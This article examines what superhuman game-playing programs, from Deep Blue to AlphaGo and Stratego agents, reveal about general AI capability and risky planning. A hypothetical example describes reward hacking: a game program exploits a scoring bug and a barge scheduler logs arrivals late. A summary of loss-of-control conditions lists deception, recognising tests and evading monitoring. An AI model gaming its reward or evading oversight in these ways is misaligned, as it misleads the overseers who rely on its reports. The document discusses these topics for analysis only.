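# How well superhuman game results have predicted general AI capability and dangerous planning

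## What do people infer when a machine beats the best humans at a game?

A game milestone is a public result in which a machine matches or beats the best human players of a game. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued such results since the 1950s, at first in checkers and chess and later in Go, poker and video games such as StarCraft. Games suit this research because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and expert players provide a standard of comparison. People have usually taken these victories as signs of how close machines are to general capability, meaning competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks a system was not specially trained for. At times they have also taken them as warnings about how dangerous machine planning could become.

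Most of the winning programs are narrow systems, meaning each can do only the task, or small family of tasks, it was built or trained for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists playing chess as an example of narrow AI, alongside ranking web search results. Whether a win by such a system provides any information about general capability depends on the conclusion one wants to draw, and people have drawn at least five.

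### How the programs work

The oldest method is tree search. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those, forming a tree of possible continuations. It scores the positions at the tips and works backwards to the move that leaves it best off against good replies. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, positions. Looking eight turns ahead means about 656 billion. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of its chess computer, puts the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching eight turns ahead would take almost an hour. Programs therefore skip unpromising branches and depend heavily on a good way of scoring positions.

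In many later programs, a neural network scores the positions. The network has layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the outputs. For example, a Go network can estimate each side's chance of winning from the stones on the board.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely. For example, a program that keeps losing after reckless attacks gradually stops making them. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train a program called Ataraxos to play Stratego, a board wargame. The training cost a few thousand dollars.

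Stratego, like poker, is a hidden-information game, meaning that players cannot see everything that matters. In chess or Go, a player can look for the move that leads to the best position. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on which other hands the player would have bet with, because the opponent considers those hands when deciding how to respond. Stratego has far more hidden information than Texas hold'em poker. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while Stratego allows more than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces.

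Language models come from a different line of research. They are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and they write a chess move the same way they write a line of an email. A language model can serve as an agent when it is connected to tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can make plans towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. For example, a model is an agent in this sense if it receives a bug report, edits the program, runs it and tries again until the bug is gone.

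A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems that are marked automatically. In an agentic benchmark, each task requires many actions, usually with tools. Games have long served as benchmarks too, with AI systems compared against human players.

### Measuring strength

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which began in chess. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

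expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives 50% when the players have equal ratings. For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−200/400) is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76% of the game points. Over 100 games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

A match score can also be converted into a rating gap. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate when Go programs became superhuman. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match, which is too short to settle who was stronger. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gap of about 363 Elo points. So if the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, the October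 version would have won more than half. This inference assumes that rating gaps add up across opponents, which may not be true, because a program can be especially good at beating its own predecessor.

Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of players they were calculated from, so a chess rating of 2800 has no equivalent in Go or in work outside games, such as accountancy.

### The main milestones

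| Year | Game | System | Opponent and result | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook (University of Alberta) | World champion Marion Tinsley; six draws, then Tinsley withdrew through illness | Two players, nothing hidden |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue (IBM) | World champion Garry Kasparov; 3.5–2.5 | Two players, nothing hidden |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players; 4–1 | Two players, nothing hidden |
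| 2017 | Poker (two-player no-limit hold'em) | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University) | Leading professionals; won | Two players, hidden cards |
| 2019 | Poker (six-player no-limit hold'em) | Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook) | Professionals; won | Six players, hidden cards |
| 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI) | OG, the reigning world champion team; 2–0 | Real-time team video game, partly hidden map |
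| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Human players online; reached the top league, Grandmaster | Real-time video game, partly hidden map |
| 2022 | Stratego | DeepNash (DeepMind) | Human players online; third in the rankings | Two players, hidden pieces |
| 2025 | Stratego | Ataraxos (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and others) | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion; 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | Two players, hidden pieces |

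Some of these results are much stronger evidence of superhuman play than others. The University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* reports that, after Tinsley withdrew, Don Lafferty challenged Chinook and tied a 20-game match, with one win each and 18 draws. This shows parity with the best humans rather than dominance. Deep Blue's score corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, but six games are too few to distinguish that from no lead. AlphaStar ranked above nearly all human players but did not show that it could beat the very best. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder, Hennes and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash as reaching human expert level, which is as much as its third place supports.

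The 2025 Stratego result is better supported. Niemeijer could adapt over the 20 games, while Ataraxos stayed fixed. Sokota and colleagues calculate that two equally strong players would produce such a lopsided record by chance less than three times in 10,000. They note that this calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not.

The number of players matters as well as the margin of victory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about inventive AI systems, treats the step from two-player poker to Pluribus's six-player game as a separate hurdle.

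Machines continue to beat the best humans at games, and training them is getting cheaper. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors to play an online real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Five conclusions, and what would test them

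In a hypothetical board game called Sluice, two players dig channels across a grid and race to carry water to the far side. Its fans consider it the deepest test of foresight ever devised. Then a program beats the world champion 18–2, and commentators begin to explain what the victory means.

Some people had always held that playing Sluice well requires general intelligence. A single program that plays at champion strength but can do nothing else would refute this *requirement claim*. The best evidence for the claim would be decades of failure by narrow systems followed by success from general ones, but a narrow program could still overturn it a year later. In the story, engineers examine the winner and find a tree search guided by a neural network that scores Sluice positions. It cannot read the rulebook or add two numbers, so the requirement claim is false.

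The *system-transfer claim* holds that the winning program itself will be useful at other tasks. Testing it means giving the program other tasks without retraining it. The Sluice program plays badly even on a board two squares wider, so this claim fails too. A failure to transfer is also evidence against the requirement claim, because if the game required general intelligence, the winner would have it and should cope with other tasks.

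That failure does not rule out the *method-transfer claim*, which is that the methods behind the win will work outside the game after retraining or redesign. Suppose engineers retrain the same kind of network to schedule barges on a real canal, and waiting times fall by a fifth compared with the best existing software. Method transfer would have succeeded even though system transfer failed. The comparison with existing software is essential because a new method that works may still be no improvement. One failed attempt may reflect poor engineering, so the claim loses credibility only after several serious attempts have failed.

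Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to build separate programs for a smaller variant of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu. The methods did transfer, but only to other games. For problems outside games, they expect the techniques to do well if engineers can build a fast and accurate simulator of the problem. That expectation is testable, but it does not cover problems without such a simulator.

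The *nearness claim* is about dates: the win shows general AI to be closer than people had thought. Testing it takes forecasts from before and after the win, and then a long wait. Probability theory gives a way to judge the size of the revision in the meantime. The odds that general AI is near should change by the ratio

P(win | general AI is near) / P(win | general AI is far off)

Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving within 20 years, and thinks a Sluice victory this year had a 60% chance if general AI is that near and a 50% chance if it is further off. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the victory should raise the forecaster's estimate from 25% to about 29%. Someone who believes the requirement claim thinks a victory is almost impossible while general AI is far off, so their ratio is huge and the same victory should raise their estimate much more. Much of the disagreement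 about how near general AI is comes from disagreement about what the game requires.

In the story, the forecasters shorten their estimates from 40 years to 15, but general AI arrives after 38. Their claim that it was near is badly wrong, even though the barges run on time. If general AI had arrived after 15 years by an unrelated route, they would have been right about the date for the wrong reasons, so a fair test must also cover how it arrived.

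The *risk claim* is that the win foreshadows how dangerous AI planning will look or fail. Testing it means identifying a specific behaviour in the game and checking whether the same behaviour, from the same cause, appears in later systems outside games. Suppose the Sluice program found a bug in the scoring software and won some of its training games by exploiting it. Years later the barge scheduler, which earns reward for low recorded waiting times, begins to log arrivals late. Both are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the intended task. The risk claim would then be right about this one failure, even if the nearness claim was wrong. If commentators had instead called the program's sacrifices ruthless and expected ruthless barge scheduling, and none had appeared, that version of the claim would have failed. A prediction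 that AI will be "ruthless" cannot be tested unless it specifies a behaviour.

### Which part of dangerous planning a game can test

The risk claim is about risk-relevant planning, which means choosing long sequences of real-world actions that could cause serious harm, for example by deceiving people or gaining resources. Software that plans delivery routes may look many steps ahead without threatening anybody, so planning alone does not qualify.

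The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path back. It gives three conditions for this. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a tendency to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Game results are evidence mainly about capabilities, and about only some of those. The capabilities the report lists include acting on plans despite obstacles, deceiving others, inferring what people believe, recognising a test as a test, evading monitoring, persuading people and making copies of oneself. Chess requires acting on plans despite obstacles, but only within the closed world of the game. Poker and Stratego also require bluffing, which creates false beliefs, but only about cards or pieces and between players who have agreed to be bluffed.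 None of these games requires a program to evade monitoring or copy itself to another computer.

Fixed rules also make planning easier in a game than in the real world. A game program receives a list of every legal move and can play millions of practice games, starting over after each loss. A system planning a fraud would have to work out which actions were possible, how particular people would respond, and what to do after a mistake it could not undo.

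The designers also supply the goal. A chess program pursues checkmate because its designers defined success that way, so its play doesn't show which goals a system would pursue under vague instructions, or whether it would give up some success to avoid hurting someone. Superhuman play is therefore evidence of one ingredient of risk-relevant planning, the ability to look ahead against an opponent, but it is almost no evidence about propensity or access. Poor play is weak reassurance for the same reason, since a system that plays chess badly might still persuade an employee to hand over a password.

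## What did experts expect from computer chess, and what followed Deep Blue?

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the design that nearly all later chess programs followed. He conceded that the problem was perhaps "of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would open the way to harder ones. He listed eight, including routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody, and thought that machines for all of them were possible in the immediate future. He was more careful about whether playing chess well requires thinking. Most people thought it did, he wrote, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

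Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Newell and Simon also made four predictions for the following ten years, in a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 and the two published in 1958. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage.

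| Prediction | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts; about 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a loose reading, the 2020s on a strict one |
| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
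| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Never |

The date when the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as discovery. McDermott's *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) mentions a new theorem that a computer at Argonne National Laboratory had proved the year before, but people had posed the problem and the machine supplied only the proof. Simon and Newell also said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

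Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, started from a similar premise but made the opposite forecast. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected that a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

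There was some evidence for Hofstadter's guess. The psychologist Eliot Hearst had argued that chess programs would never match the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts. Studies of human players also supported it. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that grandmasters considered no more possibilities than the players just below them, but went straight to the best ones. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, made the boldest claim in 1989, saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible.

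Simon expected a program to beat the best human chess players soon because he thought machines were close to being able to think. Hofstadter and Kasparov expected it to take much longer, since they thought thinking machines were far off. All three assumed that a champion program would have to choose its moves roughly as people do.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

No machine can search chess to the end. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 ways for a game to continue from the opening position. A machine checking one of them every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program must therefore score unfinished games. Without its terms for the king and for weak pawns, Shannon's rough formula was

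score = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + 0.1(M − M′)

Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and M is the number of White's legal moves. The letters with a dash are the same quantities for Black. If White is a bishop ahead and two pawns behind, with 35 legal moves to Black's 30, the score is 3 − 2 + 0.5, or 1.5 in White's favour.

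The program works backwards from these scores using a rule called minimax, which picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose White has three possible moves in a level position, Black has two replies to each, and the program counts only the pieces.

| White's move | Score after Black's weaker reply | Score after Black's stronger reply |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | +3 (Black ignores it) | −6 (Black takes the queen) |
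| Rook takes undefended pawn | +2 (Black loses another pawn) | +1 (Black loses nothing more) |
| King steps aside | 0 (Black waits) | −1 (Black takes a pawn) |

A program that scored only its own move would take the knight, for a score of +3. Minimax compares the scores in the last column and takes the pawn, because +1 is better than −6 or −1. A deeper search takes the lowest score at each of Black's turns and the highest at each of White's. Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move but can score fewer positions. Once the program has found that taking the pawn guarantees +1, it can reject the knight capture as soon as it finds that Black can capture the queen, without scoring Black's other reply.

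Deep Blue did this on a huge scale. It examined 200 million positions a second using 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors, according to Hoekenga. It evaluated up to 8,000 features of a position, such as whether an enemy pawn blocked a rook's path up the board. IBM's engineers programmed most of these features by hand with advice from grandmasters, and adjusted the features' weights after practice games. The machine also stored 4,000 opening positions and a table of perfect play for endings with five or fewer pieces.

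Shannon had thought exhaustive search too weak, and the first generation of programmers mostly built programs that considered only a few promising moves. Faster hardware later made exhaustive search the stronger method. Simon said in 1996 that the ten-year forecast had failed because he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people (New York Times report, carried in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*).

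Speed was only part of the explanation, however. In their essay in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996. They estimated that, after pruning, the machine followed four or five continuations at each turn. With 4.5 continuations, doubling the speed deepens the search by log 2 / log 4.5, or a little under half of one player's turn. They concluded that most of the improvement came from added chess knowledge. That knowledge was the part of the machine least likely to be useful for anything else.

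### The 1997 match

According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game and lost the second, resigning in a position he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. In the sixth game he apparently played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order, and he resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played better overall.

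The second game caused most of the alarm. Deep Blue passed up a move that won material and played a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov saw in it "a very human sense of danger" and suggested that a person might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat attributed the move to a longer minimax search. The program spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three, and as it searched deeper, the score of its first choice fell because Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that play.

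### What people concluded

Deep Blue undercut the claim that skilled chess requires thought. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, noted that the program could not define checkmate or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Hofstadter took the second of Shannon's options, which was to narrow the concept of thinking. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared bypassing deep thought in chess to flying without flapping wings, and said that music and literature still required a soul.

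Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, used the same comparison to argue the reverse. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He thought that any intelligent machine would consist of steps that looked just as blind as Deep Blue's, so blind search didn't prove that a machine was stupid. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later added, in MIT Technology Review (2007), that nobody knew how Kasparov's brain chose moves, so nobody could say that its methods were entirely different. This dispute was mostly about the word "thinking". McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be more than "a little bit" intelligent, and his view and Hofstadter's both implied that the machine could do nothing outside chess.

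Hardly anyone made the system-transfer claim. Seirawan called computers "really quite dumb" outside the specific tasks they calculate. He expected their main effect to be on chess itself, through their use as analysts and tutors.

Experts disagreed more about whether Deep Blue's methods would transfer to other fields. Simon and Munakata expected progress in fields such as molecular dynamics, financial risk assessment, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. But they expected it to come from combining all the available AI methods, so success there would be weak evidence that Deep Blue's own methods transferred. They also concluded from Deep Blue's limitations that systems would have to learn patterns for themselves, because programmers could not keep adding knowledge by hand.

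John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that the pursuit of tournament wins had made chess research less useful elsewhere. Researchers had long called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple subject for studying general principles, but McCarthy replied in *AI as Sport* (1997) that they had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing. Chess programmers had given up techniques that harder problems would need, such as discarding unpromising moves early and applying lessons from one position to similar ones. They had also neglected dividing a position into parts. He argued that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, while programs of the time could not search deeply. He thought that Go would require both early discarding and division into parts. He was right about early discarding, since AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue,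 did not consider every possible move (AI Business, *25 Years Ago Today*, 2022), but its designers did not have to program it to divide the board.

IBM made it harder to tell which methods deserved the credit. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Korf (1997) called the same statement on IBM's web pages inaccurate and harmful to the field in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a paper for a workshop on the match held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, DeCoste (1997) proposed a more modest use for the result that did not depend on any of the five inferences. It would serve as a baseline that more complex methods had to beat to justify their added complexity.

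After Deep Blue's win, McDermott expected many small improvements in AI rather than big breakthroughs. Schaeffer and Plaat considered the win an important milestone, but minor compared with the real-world problems AI researchers faced. This caution was reasonable, because the main argument that general AI was near had relied on the claim that playing chess well required general intelligence.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer disagreed. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), he argued that Deep Blue's calculation had turned into something like intuition in the second game. If so, enough computing power might produce general intelligence, perhaps after decades, and machines with wills of their own a few centuries later. He also predicted that machines would grow beyond human control and understanding. As evidence, he quoted Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, who said of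 its moves that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did".

Schaeffer and Plaat's account of the second game undermines the inference from calculation to intuition. The remark about understanding is more interesting, because it can be checked against later systems. The evidence was mixed even for Deep Blue. McDermott wrote that chess masters could read a log of its computations, while Kasparov complained that the printouts showed the lines it had considered but not why it chose one. Either way, the difficulty came from the number of calculations, since people had written the rules. In a modern neural network, training sets the rules, so the makers face a different and deeper problem. Krauthammer's larger fear was of machines with free will and no feelings, but he specified no behaviour that anyone could look for.

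### What came of Deep Blue

IBM estimated that the match brought it $500 million of free publicity. Its promotional literature presented the win as evidence that its computers could help customers with "larger problems" by analysing more possible solutions. The company later said Deep Blue's architecture had uses in financial modelling, data mining and molecular dynamics. The chess chips and the 8,000 features were no help in these uses, which relied on parallel processing that customers could already buy in the RS/6000 SP, the commercial computer Deep Blue ran on.

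In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls that IBM soon shut down the Deep Blue project and that other computer chess projects lost their sponsors. Eventually, a $50 program on a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters, which confirmed Seirawan's expectation that computers would become players' analysts.

Today's general models use very little of Deep Blue's design. A language model does not usually search a tree of moves and replies, and no expert writes its evaluation by hand. Campbell told AI Business in 2022 that the rise of machine learning had driven most of the progress since 1997. Deep Blue did use a little machine learning, as an IBM colleague, Gerry Tesauro, helped tune its evaluation with neural networks, but the match drew attention to its speed. Machines now do many of the tasks on Shannon's list, including translation,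 but mainly by learning from examples, so chess was not the "wedge" he had hoped for.

Simon and Munakata's advice to make systems learn was therefore the best technical judgement of 1997, and they reached it by looking at Deep Blue's main weakness. McDermott was right that the machine was narrow but underrated neural networks, which he described as one more technique that worked some of the time. Krauthammer was right that computing power would matter, although later developers used it mainly to train networks on huge amounts of data. His estimate of "decades" for general intelligence has also held up better than Hofstadter's earlier view. In a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter recalled that he had once expected general intelligence to take hundreds of years. By then he had changed his mind again, and he listed Deep Blue's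 win with later successes in Go, translation and poetry as the events that had brought down his beliefs. Deep Blue's win alone had given little reason to abandon them, since the machine could only play chess.

People who doubted that computers would beat the best chess players were also wrong, and some of them were experts. In 1984 a panel at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. McDermott told his students in 1996 that it would take many years, and Seirawan expected Kasparov to win easily in 1997. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, has said he only ever described what computers could not yet do. Doubts limited in this way were much more accurate. For example, the chess master David Levy won his 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years.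 Hofstadter's guess had no time limit, and it was wrong because he assumed that playing chess well required playing as people do.

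## What did experts conclude from AlphaGo, and who turned out to be right?

After 1997, Go replaced chess as the board game that computers could not master. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). Looking four moves ahead in Go means considering about 3.9 billion positions, some 2,600 times as many as in chess.

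Scoring those positions was an even bigger obstacle. A chess program can start by adding up the values of the pieces, whereas all stones in Go are alike. Strong players talk about "good shape", but decades of work had produced no obvious way to turn such judgements into a formula (Nielsen, 2016, *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*). From 2006, programs avoided the need for such a formula by using Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

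### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, added two neural networks to this kind of search. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

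The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on the human games worked badly because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play millions of games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each game.

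AlphaGo combines the networks by running simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, choosing at every turn the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and T is the number that have passed through the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as N increases.

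Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, and c is 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The next simulation tries C because it has had so few tries, even though A has the better average. When the simulation reaches a new position, the value network estimates its value, say 0.1, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end, say to a loss, which counts as −1. AlphaGo averages the two to get −0.45. That lowers C's average from 0.15 to 0.05 and its total to 0.19, so the following simulation goes back to A. When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations have tried.

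This selectivity let AlphaGo examine thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. But it still relied on human play. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger version trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

DeepMind removed that reliance in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The new program used no human games or hand-designed descriptions of the board, and it did not play quick games to the end to judge positions. A single network replaced the original two. It began with random play and improved in a loop. The search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training adjusted the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner.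 The improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network but played worse.

AlphaZero dropped most of the remaining Go-specific features, such as the use of rotated and reflected boards. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm with nearly identical settings to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

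AlphaZero's method worked on board games other than Go, but it still needed the exact rules of each game, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo first played a professional in October 2015, in what a University of Alberta timeline calls a secret match. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Fan was well below the world's best, so the result did not show superhuman play. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said he could not yet tell whether it was as big an event as Kasparov's defeat, but that he would not bet confidently on human supremacy lasting much longer.

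In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, winning the first three games and the fifth (Cutter Consortium, *Google's AlphaGo*, 2016). The program had improved a great deal in the five months since it played Fan Hui. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee 595 Elo points above the earlier one, which corresponds to an expected score of 97% against it. The two versions ran on different hardware, so better learning may not explain all of that gap.

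Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about the dangers of AI, published an essay while AlphaGo was winning game three. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that when an expert thinks AlphaGo has made a mistake, the expert is probably wrong. He also drew safety lessons from the match about how superhuman planning might look to the people it is defeating. After Lee won game four, Yudkowsky added a note conceding that the loss partly invalidated the essay, and he described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs". He also thought that machines might remain stronger than people but still beatable for longer than he had assumed.

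### Did the win come a decade early?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away". They cited three sources, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Only the 2014 source is evidence that the win came earlier than expected, because a forecast of at least ten years made in 2000 or 2002 is consistent with a win in 2015.

In a 2014 Wired article, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that machines would need about another ten years to beat the best human players. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Both estimates were for roughly 2024, about eight years too late.

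Other forecasts were much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, collected these examples between the Fan and Lee matches, and had publicly disputed Coulom's estimate before the Fan result came out. He knew of no careful survey of expert opinion on Go, so nobody can say what experts as a group expected. Many were surprised, though. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

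Yamashita's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Brundage acknowledged that progress had slowed after 2011, so an extrapolation made in 2014 would probably have given a later date. But he thought the usual comparison was unfair to the forecasters because earlier programs came from small teams with little computing power, and he proposed three adjustments.

- **Hardware.** The version that beat Fan used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had reported. DeepMind's own tests showed AlphaGo's rating rising from about 2,200 on the weakest setup to well over 3,000 on the strongest. A gap of 800 points means an expected score of 99%, so computing power alone covered the distance between an amateur and a professional.
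- **Data.** AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and Brundage suspected that this explained part of its strength. AlphaGo Zero later showed that a program could do without such games, though only by generating millions of its own.
- **Effort.** DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts in computer Go. Facebook's rival program had one or two people behind it and had still gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

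Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the existing trend, but that forecasters should have expected a jump once a rich company decided to try. He also pointed out that delay can make a jump look bigger. If DeepMind had waited 10 or 20 years and then run the same algorithms on the hardware of that time, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step, and observers might have attributed the jump to a sudden insight.

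His account fits the evidence better than the claim of a full decade. "A decade early" accurately describes Coulom's guess, but as a measure of how fast AI was advancing, it mixes progress in algorithms with a large increase in spending.

### Was AlphaGo a sign that general AI was near?

Yudkowsky made the boldest claim that general AI was near, on the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan. He wrote that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, was a sign that little time remained. He argued that human masters play Go largely by intuition, and that the brain supplying this intuition evolved for other purposes, so it must learn in a way that generalises well. If neural networks could now do something similar, and a single DeepMind design could also learn dozens of old Atari video games, then AI might be approaching algorithms that generalise as the brain does. He did not claim that deep learning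 itself would be the final method. He said a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs could be the next sign.

One reader objected that people use the same brain for checkers and chess as for Go, so Yudkowsky's reasoning would also have made the first champion checkers program a sign of general AI. The objection is a good one, since Deep Blue had already matched people at chess by methods very different from theirs. AlphaGo was still better evidence than Deep Blue because it learned, but how much better depends on whether the learning would extend beyond one task at a time.

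Other researchers claimed only that AlphaGo's methods could transfer to other problems. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected several reactions to AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. Rossi thought the techniques seemed general enough to use beyond games. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in AI than Deep Blue because it combined deep learning with search, and he saw "tremendous potential" in that combination. Neither predicted when general AI would arrive.

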